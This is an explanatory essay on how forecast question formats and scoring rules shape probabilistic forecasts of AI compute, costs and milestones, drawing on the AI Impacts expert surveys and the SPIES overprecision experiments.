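# How question format affects forecasts of AI compute, costs and benchmark scores

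## Ways to ask for a numerical forecast, and how they go wrong

A numerical forecast is a prediction of a quantity that nobody can measure yet. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence are numerical, such as forecasts of the compute (amount of calculation) used to train the largest model, the price of that training run, or the top score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Readers can't tell from a single best guess how wrong it might be, so forecasters usually attach probabilities to the possible values.

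Researchers ask for probabilistic forecasts of a quantity in four main ways. A threshold question asks for the probability that the quantity will pass a stated value. A binned question divides the possible values into ranges (bins), and the forecaster gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. A quantile question fixes a probability, such as 5%, 50% or 95%, and the forecaster names the value that the outcome will fall below with that probability. A continuous question asks for a whole probability curve, which the forecaster usually draws or sets with sliders. A forecaster's answers in all four formats should follow from the same forecast, but people and language models often give answers in one format that do not match their answers in another.

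### One forecast in four formats

A hypothetical forecaster predicts how much the most expensive AI training run will have cost by the end of some future year. The forecaster gives a 40% chance that the cost will be at most $1 billion, a 75% chance of at most $3 billion, and a 95% chance of at most $10 billion.

| Format | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Will the cost exceed $1 billion? $3 billion? $10 billion? | 60%, 25%, 5% |
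| Binned | How likely is a cost of up to $1 billion, $1–3 billion, $3–10 billion, over $10 billion? | 40%, 35%, 20%, 5% |
| Quantile | Which cost will the outcome stay within with probability 40%? 75%? 95%? | $1 billion, $3 billion, $10 billion |
| Continuous | What does the whole curve look like? | A curve through the same three points |

Every row describes the same cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome will be at or below x. With x in billions of dollars, F(1) = 0.40, F(3) = 0.75 and F(10) = 0.95. A threshold answer is 1 − F(x), so the chance of passing $3 billion is 25%. A bin's probability is F at its upper edge minus F at its lower edge, so the $1–3 billion bin gets 0.75 − 0.40, or 35%. Adding up the bins from the left gives F at each bin's upper edge. A quantile answer uses the same function in reverse, giving the cost that corresponds to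 a chosen probability.

The conversion is exact only at those three points. Quantile questions normally ask for values at round probabilities such as 5% or 50%, and the table isn't enough to determine this forecaster's values at those levels.

### What the answers leave out

The median must lie between $1 billion and $3 billion, because F passes 0.50 in that bin. Spreading the bin's 35% evenly over dollars puts the median at $1.57 billion. Spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space, puts it at $1.37 billion. The choice of scale also affects the chance of a cost above $5 billion, which is 19% on the linear scale and 16.5% on the logarithmic one. The forecaster gave no information that favours either scale, but the logarithmic one is usually more natural for a quantity that grows by multiplication, as compute does. The two scales differ more when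 the bin is wider. A bin from $10 billion to $1,000 billion has its midpoint at $505 billion on the linear scale and $100 billion on the logarithmic one.

Zero is infinitely far away on a logarithmic scale, so an analyst has to choose a floor for the lowest bin. When forecasting the highest cost to date, the analyst can use the current record, because that record cannot fall.

The gap is worse at the top. The forecaster gave 5% to costs above $10 billion but did not say how far above. If that 5% is spread evenly between $10 billion and $20 billion, the forecast implies an average cost of $2.95 billion. If it is spread evenly between $10 billion and $110 billion, the average is $5.2 billion. Both figures assume, for simplicity, that the probability in each of the other bins is also spread evenly and that the lowest bin starts at zero. A finance ministry or a chip maker would care about the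 difference between these averages, but the answers in the first three rows of the table are the same in both cases.

Even a continuous question can fail to record how a forecaster distributes probability within the tails. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, a continuous forecast consists of a curve over a fixed range, plus one probability for an outcome below the range and one for an outcome above it. According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus neither defines nor collects a curve outside the range.

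Bins are also hard to choose when the range of plausible outcomes is uncertain. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes how this problem changed epidemic forecasting. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had collected probabilities for bins in its influenza challenges. COVID-19 outcomes varied so much between places and over time that a sensible set of bins was hard to define. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathers forecasts from many teams, therefore asked for 23 quantiles, from the 1% point to the 99% point. Question writers can ask for quantiles without first guessing where the outcome will fall. But a forecaster whose highest quantile is the 99% point hasn't said how far above it the outcome could be in the remaining 1% of cases.

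### Incoherence, anchoring and overprecision

A set of answers is incoherent if no single probability distribution could produce it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that a cost will exceed $3 billion and, a few questions later, a 30% chance that it will exceed $10 billion. Every cost above $10 billion is also above $3 billion, so the probability of a cost between the two would have to be −5%. Threshold questions make this mistake easy because forecasters answer each one separately. Quantile answers can also be incoherent, for example if the 95% point is below the 75% point. Bin probabilities cannot conflict in this way, but they can fail to add up to 100%, although most survey software rejects such totals. A slider that produces only valid curves prevents incoherence but does not make the forecaster better informed.

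Anchoring occurs when a number in the question pulls answers toward it. Suppose one group of forecasters first considers whether the cost will exceed $1 billion, another first considers whether it will exceed $30 billion, and both then give a median. If the first group's typical median is $1.5 billion and the second's is $4 billion, the number in the opening question has moved the answers. Each person's forecast may be coherent, and nobody could detect the anchoring by looking at only one group, so it takes an experiment to establish. The edges of bins can have a similar effect, and there is separate evidence that the choice of ranges moves answers.

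Overprecision is a form of overconfidence in which a forecaster's ranges are too narrow and contain the truth less often than claimed. A forecaster who gives 90% ranges for 20 training costs should see about 18 of the outcomes land inside. If only 11 do, the ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place. Misses on both sides suggest that the ranges were too narrow, while misses only on the high side suggest that the forecaster expected too little growth. Ranges can also be too wide. When Bracher and colleagues re-examined two flu models, the 80% ranges of one had contained 88% of the outcomes and those of the other had contained all of them.

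Overprecision is hard to prove from a small sample. A forecaster whose 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated will still miss at least one of five independent questions about 41% of the time, and at least two about 8% of the time. Outcomes for AI quantities also tend to be correlated. One surprise in spending can push compute, cost and benchmark scores outside their ranges at once, so five misses may be little more evidence of overprecision than one.

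Calibration, in a sense the opposite of overprecision, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that this is nearly a single idea for yes-or-no events but splits into several for numbers, so a forecaster can pass one test while failing another. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) gives the example of a forecaster who knows the correct bell curve for each outcome but tilts it at the toss of a coin, putting 75% of the probability either above or below the true midpoint. The tilts cancel on average, so for any threshold the average stated probability of falling below it matches the share of outcomes that do. However, the forecaster's 90% ranges contain the outcome only about 87% of the time, and an evaluator who had only the average threshold answers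 could not detect this.

### Formulas for scoring the answers

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The useful ones are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A rule that scored forecasters by the probability they gave to the right answer would not be proper. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six. Under that rule, a forecaster who says 5% scores 0.80 on average, while one who gives the true probability of about 17% scores 0.72.

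*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the standard proper rules. In the versions below, lower scores are better.

The Brier score applies to threshold questions. With p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not):

Brier score = (p − o)²

If the training run costs $4 billion, the forecaster's 25% probability for "above $3 billion" scores (0.25 − 1)², or 0.5625. If it costs $2 billion, the same forecast scores 0.0625. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

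Under this rule, an incoherent pair of answers scores worse than some coherent pair whatever happens. If the forecaster who gave 25% for "above $3 billion" and 30% for "above $10 billion" had given 27.5% for both, the total of the two Brier scores at a cost of $4 billion would fall from 0.65 to 0.60. The total would also fall, by about 0.001, if the cost turned out below $3 billion or above $10 billion.

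The log score uses only the probability given to what happened:

Log score = −ln(p), for a bin or a yes-or-no answer

Log score = −ln(f(y)), for a continuous forecast

Here y is the outcome and f is the density, the slope of the cumulative distribution at y. A cost of $4 billion falls in the bin given 20%, so the log score is 1.61. Metaculus flips the sign, so higher is better. In its example, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.009 if right but loses 2.3 if wrong.

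The quantile score, or pinball score, applies to a quantile answer q at probability level τ:

Quantile score = 2 × (1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (q − y)

The expression 1{y ≤ q} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below q and 0 otherwise. Some authors drop the factor 2. The penalty grows in proportion to the distance between answer and outcome, but at different rates depending on whether the outcome is above or below the answer. For a 95% quantile, each dollar by which the outcome exceeds the answer adds 19 times as much to the penalty as each dollar by which it falls short. This imbalance makes the 95% point the best answer to give. If the actual cost is $4 billion, the forecaster's answers of $1 billion, $3 billion and $10 billion score 2.4, 1.5 and 0.6.

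The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies to the whole curve:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The CRPS integrates the Brier score over every threshold. For a threshold x, the forecast gives a probability, F(x), that the cost will be at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if it is and 0 if not. The squared difference between the two is the Brier score for that threshold. The invented forecast can serve as an example, with the probability spread evenly within bins, the top bin ending at $20 billion and an outcome of $4 billion. Adding up the Brier scores at every whole billion and multiplying by the spacing gives 1.21. Thresholds every $0.1 billion give 1.43, and as the spacing shrinks the result approaches 1.45, which is the CRPS in billions of dollars.

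The CRPS also equals the average of the quantile scores over all probability levels from 0 to 1, and *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) derives the threshold and quantile breakdowns from one formula. So two forecasters with the same beliefs would get the same score if one answered every possible threshold question and the other answered every possible quantile question. With a limited number of answers, the scores match only approximately, although Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the CRPS and a score built from 23 quantiles across 26 flu models.

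### Which scores punish a bad tail

The top bin ends at $20 billion in one version of the forecast and at $110 billion in the other. Suppose the actual cost is $50 billion.

| Score | Tail ends at $20 billion | Tail ends at $110 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, "above $10 billion" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Log score on the four bins | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Quantile score at the 95% point | 76 | 76 |
| CRPS | 45.3 | 42.7 |
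| Log score on the full curve | infinite | 7.6 |

The scores for single thresholds, bins and quantiles are the same for each version, because the answers they use are the same. The CRPS differs by about 6% between the versions. The log score on the full curve gives the short-tailed version an infinite penalty, because that forecaster assigned no probability to what happened. In line with this, *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), the manual for a software package that computes these scores, describes the CRPS as sometimes quite lenient towards extreme misses.

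The difference shows up with real forecasts. Two of the 26 flu models that Bracher and colleagues compared had fairly accurate central estimates and tails that were much too thin. They did comparatively well on the CRPS and exceptionally badly on the log score. The forecasts being scored were the same in both cases, so the format in which the teams had answered played no part in the disagreement. (These are forecasts of flu, and nobody randomised anything.)

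Whether the harsher score is better depends on what the forecast is for. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The wide forecast gets the better log score, −9.37 against −9.69 (higher is better), because it gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The narrower forecast gets the better weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS from quantiles. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Correction*, give those scores as 88.9 for the narrower forecast and 105.3 for the wide one (lower is better). If the count were hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the 95% point would have had 128 beds with the narrower forecast and 118 with the wide one. Both were far too few, but the narrower forecast would have been more useful despite its worse log score.

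Organisers who use the log score often limit its penalty for outcomes that a forecaster considered very unlikely. The flu challenge cut the score off at −10, and Bracher and colleagues note that this means it is no longer proper. Metaculus adds a small uniform layer to every curve, so no outcome inside the range has a density of zero.

No proper score solves the problem of tails entirely. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that forecasts with arbitrarily large differences in tail behaviour can have expected scores that are as close as one likes. For example, if a forecast mixes the true distribution with a one-in-a-million share of a much heavier-tailed one, the heavy tail dominates far enough out. The average score barely changes, because outcomes that far out almost never occur. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration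 of probabilistic forecasts*, allow that using several scores together might get around this, but they see no gain in using proper scores if the result is only a yes-or-no verdict on the tail. For AI forecasts, the problem appears well before the extremes in the theorem, because a calibrated forecaster expects only one outcome in 20 resolved questions to fall above the 95% point.

### Judgment, conversion and scoring

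When two formats produce different forecasts, the format may have changed the forecasters' judgment. To test this, an experimenter can randomly assign people to the formats and compare their answers at a point where no conversion is needed. One group answers the threshold question about $3 billion. The other fills in the four bins, and the experimenter adds the probabilities in the top two. If the first group averages 25% and the second 35%, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the format changed the judgment. Without random assignment, the people who chose one format may differ from those who chose the other.

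Two analysts can get different medians from identical binned answers, such as $1.57 billion and $1.37 billion, by interpolating on different scales. Converting quantiles for the log score is riskier. Bracher and colleagues point out that the analyst has to assume a density between the quantiles and a tail beyond the last one, and that the tail matters most because the worst misses have the most effect on the average score. With more than 50 US states and territories to forecast, even a perfectly calibrated model would have about one outcome a week fall outside its 98% range.

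The choice of scale also affects how forecasts are scored. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) show that for a quantity that grows exponentially, the CRPS in natural units penalizes underestimates of growth less than overestimates. Suppose the record cost is $1 billion and quadruples each year for two years, to $16 billion. A forecaster who expected it to triple each year would have forecast $9 billion and missed by $7 billion. A forecaster who was wrong by the same factor in the other direction would have forecast $28.4 billion and missed by $12.4 billion. On a logarithmic scale the two errors are equal. When Bosse and colleagues re-scored COVID-19 forecasts after taking logarithms, the ranking of the models changed. They note that differences in log score between forecasters do not depend on the scale. For ranges, *Calibration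 Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) gives a rule that measures both the width of the range and the size of the miss in orders of magnitude.

The spacing of thresholds also sets the scale on which forecasts are scored. Thresholds at $1 billion, $3 billion, $10 billion and $30 billion are roughly evenly spaced in logarithms, so the average of their Brier scores behaves like a CRPS on the logarithmic scale, even if nobody chose that scale deliberately.

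Easy questions cause the last kind of spurious difference. If the cost turns out to be $4 billion, the invented forecast has an average Brier score of 0.24 over its three thresholds. Adding thresholds at $30 billion, $100 billion and $300 billion, to which the short-tailed version gives no chance, lowers the average to 0.12. The CRPS behaves the same way when it is divided by the width of the question's range, as Metaculus did to compare continuous questions with yes-or-no ones. With the same beliefs and the same outcome, a forecast that scores 0.073 on a range from zero to $20 billion scores 0.013 on a range from zero to $110 billion. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

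## Asking for a year or for a probability: the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers largely the same forecasting questions in several years and randomly varied the format. Its surveys are therefore direct evidence of how format affects experts' forecasts. The researchers forecast dates, such as when a machine will be able to fold laundry, rather than compute, costs or benchmark scores.

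*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, run in May and June 2016. Of 1,634 researchers contacted who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, 352 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the next two surveys. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from the same two conferences, and the October 2023 survey had 2,778 from five conferences and a journal. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led every wave, mentions a fourth survey in 2024 whose results were still to come.

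Half of the respondents get what AI Impacts calls the fixed-years framing. They answer three threshold questions about time, stating the probability that a milestone will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half get the fixed-probabilities framing and answer three quantile questions, stating how many years it will take until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups are describing points on the same cumulative distribution. Each respondent sees only one framing throughout the survey.

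### How much later the fixed-years answers are

The halves can be compared without conversion when a median answer from the fixed-probabilities half matches one of the years listed for the fixed-years half. In 2016, for example, the median fixed-probabilities respondent gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 40 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave a 30% chance by that date. The other rows below come from the medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

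| Milestone (2016 survey) | Within | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone banking | 10 years | 90% | 40% |
| Folding laundry | 10 years | 90% | 55% |
| Writing a US Top 40 song | 10 years | 50% | 27.5% |
| Transcribing speech | 10 years | 50% | 65% |
| Automating truck drivers | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Automating truck drivers | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Automating retail salespeople | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
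| Automating surgeons | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| Automating AI researchers | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| Every task | 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| Every occupation | 50 years | 10% | 3% |

A lower probability for the same date means a later forecast, which is what most rows show. In a regression by Grace and colleagues, the fixed-years medians for the "every task" question are about 1.4 times as far away as the fixed-probabilities ones. The 2016 sample was too small to estimate this ratio precisely, and the standard error is compatible with anything from almost no difference to a doubling.

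The 2023 survey, with more than 800 people in each half for that question, found a large gap between the formats. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the raw median for an even chance was 20 years in the fixed-probabilities half and 40 years in the fixed-years half. The gap was also large for a much more ordinary milestone, the automation of retail salespeople. The median fixed-years respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2043, but in the fixed-probabilities half, a 50% date of 2043 was later than about 85% of the answers.

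AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, also gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities instead of years. The team tried its questions on these workers while preparing the 2016 survey. *Chance date bias* gives no figures for the size of the effect and calls the evidence modest.

The one published objection comes from Levermore (2023), who scored some of the 2016 forecasts and doubted that the effect was consistent. He picked ten of the 32 narrow tasks in that survey and found that the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. One of the five, transcription, is a mistake, because the fixed-years half gave it a 65% chance within ten years and the fixed-probabilities half gave it 50%. The corrected count is four later, three the same and three earlier, which looks like no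 effect.

In the full set, by contrast, the fixed-years answers at the ten-year mark are later for 22 tasks, the same for five and earlier for four. (The remaining task, winning the Putnam mathematics competition, can't be compared, because the fixed-probabilities half put even a 10% chance more than ten years away.) The fixed-probabilities half gave nine of Levermore's ten tasks a 50% chance within ten years, and the other a 10% chance. The gap is widest for the six tasks to which that half gave 90%. The fixed-years half was less confident about all six, giving them 51% on average. For the 15 tasks to which the fixed-probabilities half gave 50%, the fixed-years average is 42%.

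Part of that contrast is probably luck, because the tasks at 90% will include some where the fixed-probabilities half happened to contain unusually optimistic people. As few as 24 respondents considered each task, counting both halves, so four exceptions out of 31 are not surprising.

### From three answers to one date

The headline dates from these surveys combine the two halves. For each respondent, the authors fit a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers that starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. They choose the curve with the smallest total squared distance from the respondent's three probabilities. They then average everyone's curves, so the combined forecast for 2040, say, is the mean of the individual curves' probabilities for 2040. The headline date is the year when this mean reaches 50%.

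A gamma curve fits some answers well. The median fixed-probabilities answers for "every task" in 2023 were 5, 20 and 50 years, and one gamma curve gives 9%, 50% and 90% at those points. After fitting and averaging, the fixed-probabilities half reached 50% in 17 years (2040) and the fixed-years half in 34 (2057). The merged curve crossed 50% after 24 years, which is the widely quoted date of 2047. The authors weight the halves equally because, as Grace and colleagues explained in 2017, the forecasting literature gives no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate.

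A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can't always pass through a respondent's three stated points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who put 90% at 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every stated point, the merged forecast barely changed, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The choice of curve should matter more when respondents say little about the period in question. In 2023, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 10% chance that every occupation would be automated within 50 years, the longest period offered. A 50% date for such a respondent is almost entirely extrapolation, and the gamma family assumes that the milestone will eventually arrive. When Adamczewski re-ran the original method for this question, the merged forecast did not reach 80% until 2843.

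Grace and colleagues also removed 555 incoherent answers from the 2023 survey, about 3% of the total, because the stated probabilities were lower for later dates. They removed other answers in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These respondents had probably treated the three periods as separate bins and divided 100% between them. Grace and colleagues give two different counts of these respondents, 67 and 7, so it is hard to say how common the misreading was.

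### Every task or every occupation

The wording of the milestone changed the forecasts more than the format did. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions included an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption.

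| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. The forecasts put it later. In 2016, even one occupation, AI researcher, had a later 50% date than all tasks combined (50 years against 40 in the fixed-probabilities medians). Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

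The answer format can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the gap appears in both framings. In 2023, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance (fixed probabilities) gave a median of 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Those asked for the probability within 20 years (fixed years) gave a median of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations could come from a difference in meaning. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2023 results, that respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Respondents may also have forecast when employers would replace people, despite being instructed not to. In *Do AI Experts Exist?*, a blog post about the 2016 results, Peter (2017) suggested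 that some occupations consist mostly of having status. The instructions count somewhat against that reading, since they told respondents to ignore aspects of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. If any of these readings is right, the two groups forecast different events, and the gap reflects their beliefs about the world rather than an error.

The two questions also differed in what preceded them and in their instructions. The people asked about occupations first forecast when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named a job likely to be among the last automated and forecast that too. They had therefore just thought about an especially hard job to automate when they reached "every occupation", and in 2016 their medians for the two were nearly the same, at 100 years for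 the job they named and 90 for all occupations. The "every task" question had no such questions before it, but it included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the occupations question lacked. The possibility of disruption is unlikely to explain the gap by itself, because to go from 30% within 20 years down to 2%, the typical respondent would have had to think a disruption that stops automation more than 90% likely.

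Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question and merges them. Together with his other changes to the method, this moves the 50% date to 2073. He worries that readers will otherwise choose the number that suits them. Of seven articles he found that cited either 2023 result, six gave only the tasks figure. His concern is reasonable, but if the two questions mean different things, 2073 is not a forecast of either event. Testing whether the answers differ because of the questions' meaning or their order would take another experiment, such as one that puts the "every task" question at the end of a list of hard tasks.

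### What might cause the gap between framings

Both framings concern the same event, so the gap is harder to justify. The raw medians from 2023 already differ by a factor of two, so curve fitting did not create the gap.

The listed years might act as anchors. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 50 years may take them as a hint about when such milestones usually happen, which should make forecasts for near milestones later and forecasts for distant ones earlier. The answers for laundry and telephone banking fit this prediction, but those for AI research don't. The fixed-probabilities half put a 50% chance of automating AI researchers at 50 years, while the fixed-years half gave that date only 10%, a figure that anchoring should have raised. A direct test would require showing different lists to randomly chosen groups. The "every task" question lists 40 years instead of 50, because of a mistake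 in 2016 that the team kept for consistency, but it doesn't provide this test because everyone who saw it in the fixed-years half saw the same list.

People may also avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who is nearly sure that a milestone will arrive within ten years might still write 60%, while the fixed-probabilities format makes them name a year for 90%. This would explain why the gap is widest for the tasks that look easiest. But the same reluctance should raise the probabilities of remote milestones, and in 2023 the median probability of automating every occupation within ten years was 0%. More than a quarter of the fixed-years respondents also gave a 100% probability that retail salespeople would be automated by 2073.

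Misreading the fixed-years question could account for part of the gap between the two formats. Suppose a respondent thinks a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in the first ten years, a 30% chance in the next ten, and a 60% chance after that but within 50 years. The correct fixed-years answers are the cumulative probabilities, 10%, 40% and 100%. If the respondent instead gives the probability for each separate period, 10%, 30% and 60%, the forecast comes out too late. Those three numbers are coherent, so the authors would keep them unless the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Nobody has published an estimate of how many such answers remain, but they would have to be a large share to account for a doubling.

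The distortion could instead come from the fixed-probabilities framing, which assumes that the chance will reach 90% at some point. A respondent who doubts this has to write "never" in a box meant for a number. The authors recorded such answers as 100 million years. For the automation of every occupation, the mean answer for the 90% date is about one million years, which implies that only about 1% of respondents wrote "never" or something like it. Other doubters may have entered a large round number, such as 100 or 200. This would make the fixed-probabilities forecasts too early for remote milestones, where anchoring and caution about extremes both fail as explanations. This is a guess that no survey has yet tested.

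### Which half has been more accurate

AI Impacts has said that it does not know which framing is more reliable, and for years nobody could check. When Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, he used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because none of the fixed years had arrived. He judged that 10 of the 32 narrow tasks had been achieved, while the medians implied roughly nine. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the forecasts, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

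Levermore also calculated that the score would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) if every date had been 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer. This doesn't clearly count against the fixed-years answers, which are later, because the forecasts he scored were already more cautious than the ones people had made. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the question, so a task given a 10% chance at three years and 50% at ten counted as 10% after five and a half.

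The ten-year answers from 2016 came due in mid-2026, so both framings can now be scored on the same date. For 24 of the 32 tasks, the medians give an exact ten-year probability in both framings. The scores depend heavily on which tasks count as feasible.

| Tasks counted as feasible by mid-2026 | Brier score, fixed probabilities | Brier score, fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the eight that Levermore accepted in 2023 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
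| All but the three that need a robot body | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| All 24 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

The first row is out of date. Levermore judged the tasks in February 2023, more than three years before the deadline, and called his count conservative because laboratories may have reached milestones without announcing them. Most of the tasks he rejected need only software, and AI software has improved greatly since then. The second row, where the fixed-probabilities half did better, is therefore probably closer to the truth.

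The lead could still disappear. Four tasks affect the scores most, because the fixed-probabilities half was 90% sure of them: telephone banking, folding laundry, beating the best StarCraft players from video of the screen, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. If those four were not feasible by mid-2026 and all the others were, the halves would tie at 0.39. Each task has demanding conditions (the laundry robot must match a shop employee for both speed and quality, for instance), so two fair judges could disagree about which half did better.

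The 24 tasks are not independent tests of the formats, because one surge of progress in language models made many of them feasible together. Any format that produces earlier dates would have looked more accurate over that decade. If AI had stalled after 2016, the fixed-years half would have been more accurate on most of the tasks.

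## Does giving a probability to every outcome reduce overconfidence?

The AI Impacts surveys asked each respondent for three points on a curve. A binned question asks for more, because respondents must give a probability to every possible outcome, and some psychologists have argued that doing this makes people less overprecise. Most of the experiments testing this idea assigned people to formats at random, but none was about AI. Participants forecast temperatures and sports scores, or estimated things like commuting times and the years US presidents were first elected.

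People usually give ranges that are much too narrow: McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time. Knowing the subject does not seem to raise that rate. They asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the IT industry and the university. People who knew a subject well gave ranges whose midpoints were closer to the truth, but they also made the ranges narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. If AI researchers behave the same way, their best guesses about training costs will be closer to the truth than an outsider's, but their 90% ranges will miss it just as often.

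Asking for the two ends of a range separately reduced overconfidence in a 2004 study by the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman. They collected 80% ranges either by asking for the whole range at once or by asking two quantile questions, one for a value with a 90% chance of being too low and one for a value with a 90% chance of being too high. According to a blog post that Mandelkern co-wrote, ranges given all at once contained the truth 39% of the time, and ranges built from separate ends did so 57% of the time, which is still far below 80%.

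### The SPIES method

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) thought that people leave extreme values out of their ranges because those values never come to mind. Their method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), divides the whole range of outcomes into bins and asks for a probability for each. Forecasters therefore have to consider every bin, including those they give a probability of zero.

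Forecasters who give a probability to every bin don't state a 90% range, so Haran and colleagues compute one. They start with the most probable bin and add neighbouring bins while the total stays at or below 90%. They then add the fraction of the next bin needed to reach exactly 90%.

The invented forecast of the most expensive training run puts 40%, 35%, 20% and 5% in its four bins. The first two bins hold 75%, so the rule adds three quarters of the $3–10 billion bin to reach 90%. The computed range runs from zero to $8.25 billion, and the 10% left out is all on the high side. The same forecaster's 5% and 95% quantiles would be about $0.1 billion and $10 billion. Both ranges hold 90% of the forecast's probability, but a cost of $9 billion falls outside the first and inside the second. An analyst who compares hit rates across formats for a lopsided quantity like cost has to check which kind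 of range each format produced.

### The three original experiments

| Experiment | Format | Ranges containing the truth | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Temperature in Pittsburgh | 90% range | 74% | 23.6°F |
| | 5% and 95% quantiles | 74% | 33.2°F |
| | SPIES | 88% | 31.8°F |
| 2. Temperature in Washington | 90% range | 29% | – |
| | SPIES | 74% | about 33°F with 10-degree bins |
| 3. Election years of presidents | 90% range | 54% | 18.2 years |
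| | SPIES | 77% | 36.3 years |

In the first experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead, each answering in all three formats in random order. Only the SPIES ranges had a hit rate statistically indistinguishable from 90%. They were no wider on average than the quantile ranges, but eight of the quantile ranges extended below 30°F or above 119°F, which raised the average width without improving the hit rate of the others.

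For the second experiment, Haran and colleagues recruited 116 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly gave them either an ordinary 90% range question or one of four SPIES forms. The forms covered 100 or 200 degrees, in 10 or 20 bins, plus a bin at each end for anything more extreme. Every version had a higher hit rate than the ordinary question. The comparison group was small, though. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply that 24 people gave ordinary ranges, and seven of them were right. (The choice of bins also changed how wide the computed ranges were, which is a problem in itself.)

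The hit rates in these two experiments are weaker evidence than they look. The outcomes barely varied, from 67°F to 73°F in Pittsburgh and from 31°F to 40°F in Washington, so each experiment was close to many people forecasting the same event. The outcomes were also near the middle of the forms. In Washington, both the 100-degree and the 200-degree scales were centred on 34.5°F. Someone who knew nothing about the city's weather and spread the probability evenly over the bins would have counted as right.

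The third experiment addresses this objection. In a laboratory, 334 people estimated the years in which 16 twentieth-century presidents were first elected, with the right answers spread across the century. Each person used SPIES, with one bin per decade, for eight presidents and ordinary 90% ranges for the other eight. Half started with SPIES and half with ordinary ranges. The SPIES ranges were twice as wide and contained the truth 77% of the time, compared with 54% for the ordinary ranges. This is a large improvement but still 13 points short of 90%.

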